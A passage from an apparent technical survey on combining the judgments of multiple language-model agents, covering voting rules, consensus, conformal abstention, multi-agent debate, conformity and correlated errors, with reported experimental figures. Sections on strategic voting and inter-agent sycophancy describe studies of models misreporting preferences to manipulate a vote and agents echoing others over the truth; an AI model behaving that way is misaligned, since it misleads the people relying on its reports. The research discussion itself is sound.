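| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

The median output and workforce imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, not 2,900 billion. The averages imply 3,090 billion, not 3,016 billion.

### Consistency, manipulation and truth

Dietrich and List prove that changing the rule can't solve this without giving something up. They list six requirements:

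- The rule accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- The group's judgments are always consistent.
- Every agent counts equally.
- When the group is divided between two complete sets of judgments, the rule favours neither set in advance.
- The group's judgment on each claim depends only on the agents' judgments on that claim.
- If an agent changes its judgments to match the group's, the group's judgments stay the same.

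No rule meets all six requirements if the problem allows three or more judgments that conflict together but become consistent when any one of them is removed. The climate claims and the GDP estimates are both such problems. Taking the median on each question violates only the second requirement. Averaging violates the second and the last. Choosing the complete set of judgments that the most agents submitted keeps the group consistent but violates the fifth, because an agent's view on one claim can affect the result on another.

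The last two requirements protect against manipulation, though they are the easiest to question. Dietrich and List prove that if a rule accepts all consistent judgments but breaks either requirement, an agent can sometimes pull the result towards its own view by misreporting. Suppose five agents estimate a repair time at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 hours. The average is 30, and the agent that estimates 50 can raise it to 40 by reporting 100. The median is also 30, and it stays there whether that agent reports 50 or 100. The agent could move the median only by reporting less than 30, which would push the median further from the agent's own estimate. But for linked problems, no rule can meet the first four requirements and also be safe from manipulation.

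The median is also a good estimate of the truth under assumptions like those of Condorcet's jury theorem. Each agent must have less than a 50% chance of overestimating the true value and less than a 50% chance of underestimating it. An agent can meet this condition and still rarely be exactly right. Suppose independent agents are each exactly right 20% of the time, too low 40% and too high 40%. The median is exactly right 30% of the time with three agents, 47% with nine and about 96% with 101. Because the true values are consistent with each other, contradictions between the medians also disappear as such a group grows.

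Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, because shared evidence and other common causes can mislead everyone at once. They therefore prove a weaker result for agents that only tend to be competent, meaning that helpful circumstances are at least as likely as equally misleading ones. Larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy no longer approaches 100% if circumstances are sometimes misleading.

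A group can restore consistency by judging only the premises and deriving the rest. If output per worker and the workforce are the premises, the group's GDP estimate is 2,756 billion euros. The result depends on which claims are treated as premises. In the climate example, if the premises are p and "if p, then q", the group must accept q, which two of the three experts reject. If the premises are p and q, the group must reject "if p, then q", which two of them accept. The method therefore works best where some quantities are clearly inputs and others are calculated from them.

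### Do models vote strategically?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that ordinary elections can be manipulated too. According to *Electoral Systems Used around the World* (2016), a dictatorship is the only rule that never rewards a false ballot among those that always pick a single winner from three or more options, any of which can win. In the server example, the two agents that rank B first could both vote for C under the plurality rule, and C would beat A, their last choice, by 4–3. Manipulation can also backfire. If these two agents moved C to last place under the Borda count to help B, A would win with eight points.

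*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can find such opportunities. It has 600 small elections under five voting rules, each with five voters and three to five options. The model receives its own preferences, the other four ballots and the voting rule. A program tries every ballot the model could submit to determine whether a false one would help, and in exactly half the elections one does. The model is told to vote sincerely in some runs and to get the best result it can in others.

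The benchmark paper reports no results for language models, only reference points such as a 22% success rate for random ballots in the elections where manipulation is possible. The benchmark has therefore not been used to test whether models can manipulate these elections, or whether they do so without being told to.

Experiments outside voting show large differences between models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) used a bidding task in which honest bidding is the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout made an honest winning bid in all 30 runs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that model agents in simulated matching markets reported their preferences truthfully more often than people did in comparable experiments. Theory predicts more honest reports under a rule where lying never helps than under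 one where it sometimes does, but the agents did not always follow this pattern.

Votes can also change for non-strategic reasons. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) found that the votes of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 depended on the order of the options. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 vote on their answers to difficult science questions. GPT-5 chose its own answer in 81.0% of its votes. This need not be strategic, since an agent that believes its answer is right should vote for it. But the figure rose to 88.4% when the answers carried the models' names, and the share of tied votes rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. When agents could see the votes already cast, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. Hiding names and running totals is a simple way to avoid both effects.

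### Voting compared with consensus

A group can also keep talking until enough members agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules. Its three agents ran on the same Llama 3 model in different expert roles. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed a question for three rounds and then voted by choosing one answer, ranking the answers, distributing points among them or approving any number of them. Under the consensus rules, the agents stated whether they agreed with the current answer, and the discussion ended when more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed.

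The table gives the average for each family of rules, leaving out approval voting. The last column shows the results for a single agent that reasons step by step. The first three tests mainly require knowledge, and the last three mainly require reasoning.

| Test | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus | 70B, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
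| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

Based on the 8B results, Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2 points on average, and consensus for knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8. The 70B model's results support this advice much less. Voting's lead on reasoning falls to 4.4 points, all of it due to the reading test, and consensus leads on knowledge by only 0.7. Voting's huge lead on the murder mysteries with the 8B model arose partly because the model failed to follow the instructions under the consensus rules. On four of the six tests, a single 70B agent beat both voting and consensus. Voting also took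 more rounds of discussion than consensus, 3.38 on average against 1.42, so the comparison varies the amount of discussion as well as the decision rule.

Approval voting was unsuitable because the agents tended to approve every answer. On MMLU, 59% of discussions with the 8B model ran to the final round, most of them without reaching a decision. With the 70B model, the other three voting rules scored within 3.5 points of each other on every test.

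### Rules that can decline to decide

A voting rule can abstain when agreement is too weak. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a simple version in which five models answer only if at least three, four or all five agree. For five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the results would be:

| Votes required | Right | Wrong | No answer |
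|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 52.8% | 3.1% | 44.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 16.8% | 0.2% | 83.0% |

Requiring more votes to accept an answer removes wrong answers faster than right ones, but only if the agents don't make the same mistakes. If they do, even a unanimous vote can often be wrong, and you can't tell how often from the number of votes required.

*Conformal social choice*, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) present in *From Debate to Decision*, sets the threshold from questions with known answers. It works as follows:

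1. Several models discuss a multiple-choice question, and each gives a probability for every option.
2. The program averages these probabilities.
3. For each of n calibration questions, the program computes a score of one minus the average probability of the correct option. A high score means that the group gave the truth little support.
4. The designer chooses an acceptable miss rate α, such as 5%. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off q.
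5. On a new question, every option with an average probability of at least 1 − q survives. If exactly one survives, the system acts on it. If several do, a person chooses among them, and if none does, a person reviews the whole question.

With 99 calibration questions and α at 5%, the cut-off is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.90, the system keeps only options with an average probability of at least 0.10. If three options have probabilities of 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06, only the first remains, and the system would act on it. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, two options remain, and the system would pass both to a person.

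The correct option is guaranteed to be among the survivors at least 95% of the time, averaged over questions and calibration samples. This holds even if the models are uncalibrated and their errors are correlated, because the program measures the performance of the group as a whole. The guarantee does depend on *exchangeability*, which means that the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, so that any of them could equally well have been the new one. A system calibrated on last year's exam may lose the guarantee on this year's.

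The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the system is right when it acts alone, which it does when only one option survives. Suppose only one option survives on 20 of 100 questions, and the correct option is missing on five of the 100. If all five are among those 20, the system is right only 75% of the time when it acts alone. The guarantee applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops the discussion as soon as one option survives.

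Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the method with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions. After four rounds, the models agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 586 times. With α at 5%, the method flagged 81.9% of these cases for human review, but also 31.9% of the 3,434 cases in which the models agreed on the right answer. It therefore caught about 480 errors but required about 1,095 unnecessary reviews. In law, it flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements and 95.9% of the right ones, so a person had to check nearly every answer the models agreed on. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong agreements.

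A much simpler rule, which acts only when the highest average probability is at least 0.95, did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method's advantages are that it comes with a guarantee and gives the reviewer a short list of candidates.

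## Debate before the vote

A vote counts only the agents' answers, not their reasons. If one of three agents finds the penalty clause in a contract and the other two overlook it, the wrong answer wins two to one, even though quoting the clause would prove the first agent right. *Multi-agent debate* is meant to make use of such reasons. The agents read each other's answers and may revise their own over several rounds, usually before a vote. But the agent that found the clause may give in to the other two.

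### The protocol and its variants

Yilun Du and colleagues published the standard version in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe it as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. The program sends each agent the question again, together with its own last response and those of the other agents. If the responses are too long, a model summarises them first. The prompt asks the agent to treat the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer.
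3. All the agents reply at the same time, and step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The program takes a vote over the final answers.

With five agents and two rounds of exchange, debate takes 15 model calls, compared with five for a simple vote. In ten of those calls, the model also reads five earlier responses.

The main variants of debate differ in which answers each agent sees. In the full version, every agent sees all the others' answers. In a sparse version, each agent sees only a few, such as those of its two neighbours in a ring. In a centralised version, one agent merges the others' answers into a new answer in every round. Some designs also add a judge that reads the debate and picks an answer, or give the agents roles such as mathematician or lawyer.

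### What debate adds to a vote

A debate that ends in a vote can beat a single agent even if the discussion adds nothing. To separate the effect of debate from that of voting, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote over five initial answers. It tested two small models on seven tasks: arithmetic, the GSM8K word problems, medicine, formal logic, two tests of common sense, and one of judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks.

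| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| All see all, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All see all, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each sees a few, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Each sees a few, five rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| One agent merges, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| One agent merges, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

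The vote beat every form of debate for both models, and longer debates were mostly worse than short ones.

Qwen's average depends heavily on one test. On 100 arithmetic problems, the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate among all agents scored 76%. Voting works unusually well on arithmetic because wrong answers rarely match. On the other six tests combined, the debate scored 73.4% and the vote scored 73.2%. Llama's result is more general, since the vote was ahead on five of the seven tests.

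Larger models narrowed the gap between voting and debate but did not reverse it. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the two-round debate 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored within about one point of each other on all four tests that Choi and colleagues tried. When the agents had roles, debate beat the vote in medicine, by 84.2% to 82.4%, but lost on GSM8K, by 80.3% to 93.7%.

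Earlier reports of gains from debate may partly reflect how the software extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted Qwen's GSM8K answers with a rule from earlier work, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the agents to mark the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. A second round can raise the score simply because an agent restates its answer in a form the software recognises.

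### Belief as an urn of balls

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model that treats an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a possible answer, and the agent's probability of giving that answer equals the colour's share of the balls. In each round of debate, the agent adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it sees, including its own.

Suppose five identical agents each start with three red balls, for the right answer, and two blue ones. Each has a 60% chance of being right, so on average three of the five first answers are right. If each agent adds three red balls and two blue ones to match those answers, six of its ten balls are red, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, four right answers would raise the share to 70%, and two would lower it to 50%.

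In general, let p be the share of balls for the right answer, A the number of balls, n the number of answers the agent sees, and c the number of those that are right. The new share is

$$p'=\frac{A\,p+c}{A+n}$$

If the agents it hears from are right with the same average probability p, the expected value of c is np. The expected new share is therefore

$$E[p']=\frac{A\,p+n\,p}{A+n}=p$$

A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which rises or falls with each bet but on average stays the same.

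The result needs several assumptions:

- The agents choose from a fixed set of answers and update only by counting the answers they see.
- Every answer counts the same, however good the argument for it and however confident the agent behind it.
- An agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it hears from. This is true if all the agents start out identical and all see each other.

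In a ring of four agents, the third assumption can fail after one round. If only one agent is right at first, its two neighbours see the right answer but the agent opposite does not, so the neighbours' beliefs now differ from the opposite agent's. If the models differ, each agent's belief may drift, but the expected change in the group's average belief is still zero if all agents see each other's answers and all the urns hold the same number of balls.

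In this model, every answer counts the same, which removes the main reason for debating. An answer that quotes the penalty clause has no more effect than a bare "no". The proof shows what happens if agents only count answers, and experiments are needed to show whether real agents also weigh the arguments.

The evidence largely fits head-counting. On most tests, the average agent's accuracy hardly changed between the first and fifth rounds, although Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% in formal logic. Choi and colleagues also used the sparse version to re-run single rounds five times from the same starting point. In one of these rounds, Qwen's accuracy went from 40.0% to an average of 41.0% across the five runs.

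However, these comparisons appear to start after the first exchange, and accuracy sometimes changed during that exchange. Qwen solved 81.4% of the arithmetic problems when working alone, but the average agent solved only 54.0% in round 1. The drop could be due to agents copying each other's mistakes or to answers being cut off at the 512-token limit.

### How talk itself creates correlation

Debate can make the vote that follows less accurate, even if it leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged. In the urn example, a vote over the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five now have the same updated belief, which can be anywhere from 30% to 80%. When most of the first answers were wrong, all the agents lean towards the wrong answer. A vote after the exchange is right 66.7% of the time.

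The vote loses more accuracy when the agents' initial beliefs are weaker and other agents' answers influence them more. If each urn starts with the equivalent of 0.6 red and 0.4 blue balls, the vote after one exchange is right 64.6% of the time. In the extreme case, the five agents would act like copies of a single agent, and the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

The correlation that debate introduces adds to any that the agents had before they talked. It also makes the tally harder to interpret, because when five agents agree after a debate, three of them may be repeating the first two instead of reaching the answer on their own, as they would have without a debate.

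### When debate should beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues reached a more favourable result in 2025. They assume, according to Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, that each response reflects an underlying interpretation of the question, and that agents judge how well every response fits each possible interpretation. Combining these judgements works like multiplying odds. Suppose a right and a wrong interpretation are equally likely at first. If two vague responses are each twice as likely under the wrong interpretation, and one precise response is ten times as likely under the right one, the combined odds are 10 to 4 in favour of the right interpretation, although a vote would go two to one against it.

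Hu, Tan and colleagues prove that debate can beat a vote over the first answers if three conditions hold:

- Given the interpretation, an agent's next response doesn't depend on the wording of the question or on what others have said.
- At least one first response fits the true interpretation better than it fits any other.
- Some further mathematical conditions hold.

The first condition fails if agents copy each other or share a misconception that the model doesn't represent. One of the supporting results also shows only that a round does better when the pool contains a strongly correct response, not that accuracy rises from one round to the next.

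The two theories are compatible because they describe agents that respond differently to what they read. Debate helps if agents give good arguments more weight than bad ones, and has no effect on average if they only count answers.

### Adding confidence to the debate

One simple way to weight answers is by the agents' stated confidence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modify the urn model so that an answer adds more balls when its agent is more confident. Suppose three of five answers are right, with an average confidence of 8 out of 10, and the two wrong answers average 6. The right answers then supply 24 of the 36 new balls, or 67%, instead of 60%. If more confident agents are more likely to be right, the expected belief in the right answer rises during the debate.

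The same mechanism helps wrong answers when agents are more confident in them. If the right answers have a confidence of 6 and the wrong ones 8, the right answers supply only 53% of the new balls. The overconfident models in Armstrong's programming tests show that this can happen.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the agents, rewarding them for right answers and for confidence that matched their accuracy. The training also taught them to consider other agents' confidence. In some debates, the program made the starting answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping the five with the most distinct results. The table shows average accuracy over six tests, two of which the training didn't cover.

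| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Trained debate with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Trained debate with confidence, varied first answers | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Trained debate without confidence, varied first answers | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Trained debate beat the vote by 1 to 2 points. This comparison favours debate, because the voting agents had no such training. The last two rows are a fairer test of confidence, which added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

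For Qwen, choosing varied starting answers raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79.2% to 91.0%. But it also discards how often each answer appeared. If six of ten samples give 25 and the other four all differ, the program keeps one copy of each answer, so the agents can't see that 25 was the most common.

### Debating only when an agent is unsure

Debate also uses less computation if it happens only on questions where it might help. Yoa and colleagues propose such a method, LASE, in which one agent leads and the others only advise. The leader answers first. The program then checks the answer's token probabilities and stops if confidence was high for every token. Otherwise, a second agent criticises the answer, and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, another agent offers support, and an expert agent may follow.

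The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Problems and model | One agent | Vote of seven | Debate of three | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| MATH-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
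| Hardest MATH problems, GPT-4.1 mini | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |

LASE's clear advantage over the vote is that it uses fewer tokens. On MATH-500 with Gemini, it used about a fifth as many and scored 0.8 points higher, a difference of four problems. Running LASE five times and taking a vote raised accuracy to 88.0%, with about the same number of tokens as the ordinary vote. On the hardest problems, full debate also beat the vote, but it used two and a half times as many tokens. GPT-4.1 mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on the general set, which is odd and may mean that the grading differed.

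Yoa and colleagues also prove a minimum gain over the leader working alone. Suppose the leader is unsure on 20% of questions, a consulted agent supplies a strongly correct response half the time, and seeing one raises the leader's chance of being right by 30 percentage points. Overall accuracy then rises by at least 0.2 × 0.5 × 30, or 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that bad advice does no harm on average.

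The method can't catch a confident mistake. When every token in the answer had a probability of at least 0.99, the answer was right 85.5% of the time. A system that accepts these answers without consulting other agents will miss the 14.5% that are wrong.

### Right answers abandoned

The assumption that bad advice does no harm is often false. Wynn and colleagues formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, with two rounds of debate, and repeated this five times. The table compares four of the groups' votes before and after the debate.

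| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Across all ten groups and three tests, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 cases, though many changes were small enough to be chance. It fell for every group on CommonsenseQA, by 3.4 points on average. Average accuracy on the GSM8K word problems barely changed. Agents can check each other's arithmetic step by step, which may make bad arguments easier to reject in word problems than in common-sense questions.

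More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That alone doesn't show that agents find bad arguments more convincing, because an agent that starts out mostly right has more right answers to change. For example, an agent that starts out right on 80 of 100 questions, abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones makes eight harmful changes and six helpful ones.

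Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it, and less likely to do so the more agents agreed. This looks like *conformity*, a tendency to move towards the group's view regardless of the evidence. But a right answer that no other agent gives is also more likely to be a lucky guess, which the agent might have changed on a second attempt anyway.

Wynn and colleagues also told the agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more.

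### Debate against working alone

A fair test of debate needs a comparison group whose agents revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made this comparison using groups of ten identical agents. Each agent answered once and revised twice under one of three conditions. In debate, each agent saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether a longer prompt alone changes the result. Each group then took a plurality vote.

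GSM-Hard contains word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
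| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in all six cases, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. For Llama, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, even reasoning about other problems helped more than reasoning about the problem at hand, perhaps because that other reasoning contained arithmetic steps the agents could reuse.

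Debate also made agreement a worse guide to accuracy. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, but the group's answer was right less often after debate. Some of the extra agreement was *false agreement*, in which agents accept the same false claim.

Debate can make individual agents more accurate without improving the group's vote. Qwen agents in the GSM-Hard debates abandoned 6.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones. But if nine agents are already right, correcting the tenth doesn't change the result. A debate improves the result only if it turns a wrong majority into a right one, and that is the hardest change for agents that tend to follow the majority.

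Having the right answer in the group wasn't enough either. After the debate, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer on 81.0% of the MMLU-Hard questions, but the vote was right on only 62.0%. With ten agents and four options, some of those right answers were probably guesses, so the agents may not have backed them with arguments strong enough to meet Hu, Tan and colleagues' second condition.

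When Ministral collapsed on GSM-Hard, its agents abandoned 70.0% of their right answers. The model seems to have handled the long prompts poorly, and a limit of 350 tokens per reply may have made this worse. Conformity was not the cause, since agreement was lower after debate (42.3%) than after self-correction (55.2%).

### Measuring sycophancy between agents

*Sycophancy* in language models usually means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied the same behaviour between agents, using the larger models Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. When two agents first disagreed and one was right, their debate failed to end with both agents right 55% to 86% of the time.

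When a judge chose the final answer, the failure rate for two agents was 36% to 46%. Part of the difference from the rate without a judge arises because continuing disagreement also counts as a failure when there is no judge. A judge that picked at random between one right and one wrong answer would fail 50% of the time, so these judges were only somewhat better than chance. With three agents, adding a judge raised the failure rate in five of eight comparisons but also raised accuracy slightly in all eight.

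Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy by having GPT-5 mini read the debates and rate from 0 to 100 how far each agent echoed the others without reasoning of its own. On CommonsenseQA, this rating had a correlation of 0.902 with how often agents gave up right answers during a disagreement. However, the two measures overlap because the instructions to GPT-5 mini list changing an answer to match others as a sign of sycophancy. An agent that switches will therefore tend to score high on both.

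Yao and colleagues also tried to control the behaviour with instructions that ranged in eight steps from "troublemaker", which readily disagrees, to "peacemaker", which seeks harmony. Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst. The best settings often combined the two types, but the benefit was small. For two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, the best of 45 combinations scored 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without the instructions. Some of that difference probably comes from picking the best of so many results.

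### Who should hear whom

If discussion spreads errors, limiting which agents see each other's answers might contain them. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* by having seven agents judge whether 448 claims checked by the website Snopes were true. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3-70B. In some networks, each agent exchanged verdicts with two to six others for up to ten rounds. In others, agents reported directly or through intermediaries to a central agent, which decided after one round.

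Each agent stated a verdict and its confidence in it, and a formula then updated the verdict. A setting, α, determined how much an agent's own view counted relative to its neighbours' views. At α = 0.75, which usually worked best, an agent's own view counted three times as much as that of one equally confident neighbour, so two such neighbours could not overturn it. In a group of seven equally confident agents who all saw each other's verdicts, at least five of the other six had to disagree with an agent to change its verdict.

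At this setting, GPT-4o groups were right 79% of the time when each agent had two neighbours and 85% when each had six. The groups with six neighbours per agent also agreed faster, in 3.4 rounds on average instead of 5.1. However, Han and colleagues found that denser networks also produced more wrong verdicts with high confidence. When agents ignored their own views altogether, the accuracy of the fully connected group fell from 85% to 74%, so letting agents keep some independence mattered more than the number of links.

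A central agent limits the spread of errors between the other agents, but makes the result depend on one model. The verdict was right 82% of the time with GPT-4o at the centre and GPT-3.5 in one of the two branches, and 77% of the time with the two models swapped. After the swap, the central GPT-3.5 agent agreed with the GPT-3.5 branch 81% of the time and with the GPT-4o branch 69% of the time, although the GPT-4o branch was more accurate.

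Other experiments suggest that removing links between agents has a limited effect. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let each Qwen agent see two others instead of nine, the rate at which agents adopted the most common answer fell only from 73.4% to 69.4% on GSM-Hard, and from 85.5% to 77.2% on MMLU-Hard. Some of this conformity is reasonable, since the most common answer is often right. In Choi and colleagues' two-round debates, the sparse network raised Qwen's arithmetic score from 76% to 84%, but the vote without debate scored 99%.

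## How correlated errors limit a vote

Most groups of agents fall between exact copies of one another and independent voters, and we can measure where with a formula from survey statistics.

### The effective number of votes

Each vote scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The correlation r between the scores of two agents with the same accuracy p is their covariance divided by the variance of each score, p(1 − p). If each agent errs on 20% of questions and both err on the same 15%, the covariance is 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.11, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and r is 0.11 / 0.16 ≈ 0.69.

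The variance of the total score of n agents is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right votes, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{share})=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\,r\bigr]$$

For m independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the n correlated ones:

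$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Nine votes whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.4 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 2.1, independent votes. As the number of votes n grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of votes is equivalent to more than 2.5 independent ones.

| Votes cast | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
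| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for surveys that interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. Bay and Yearick point out that if the correlation varies between pairs of agents, the formula still holds with the average correlation, provided the agents are equally accurate. A correlation of 0.4 is realistic, since the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39.

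The effective number of votes describes how precisely the share of right votes measures the agents' accuracy, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose two groups each have nine agents with an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.4, which the formula counts as 2.1 votes. In the first group, all nine agents copy a single answer on 40% of questions and vote independently on the rest. Their majority is right 82.1% of the time, more often than that of three independent agents. In the second group, every agent is always right on 48% of questions and independently right 42% of the time on the others. Their majority is right only 64.3% of the time, less often than a single agent.

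A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) calculates that its 21 judge configurations are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge.

### Hard questions make repeated samples correlated

Runs of the same model have the same weaknesses, so their errors coincide on questions that are hard for that model. Suppose a run answers a given question correctly with probability q, which varies from question to question and averages p. The correlation between runs is then the variance of q divided by p(1 − p).

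Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. It is right 90% of the time on 60 of them and 40% of the time on the other 40. One run scores 70% on average. The variance of q is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, and dividing by 0.21 gives a correlation of 0.29. Extra runs make the majority more reliable on the 60 easier questions but less reliable on the 40 harder ones:

| Runs per question | Majority right on the 60 | Majority right on the 40 | Overall |
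|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 70.6% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15.4% | 66.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The vote is most accurate with three runs. Beyond that, the losses on harder questions outweigh the small remaining gains on easier ones. As more runs are added, the effective number of votes keeps rising towards 3.5, while overall accuracy falls to 60%. Bay and Yearick therefore treat the two limits separately. The correlation limits how precisely repeated runs can measure a model's accuracy, while a vote is limited by the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

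*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a similar split when GPT-OSS-120B judged coding agents' work against a list of criteria. On 80.2% of the criteria, most of its nine runs were right, and voting brought accuracy close to 100%. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero is guaranteed because this group consists of the criteria that most of the same nine runs got wrong. The drop from 10.5% to 4.4% shows how quickly additional votes outnumber the occasional right answer.

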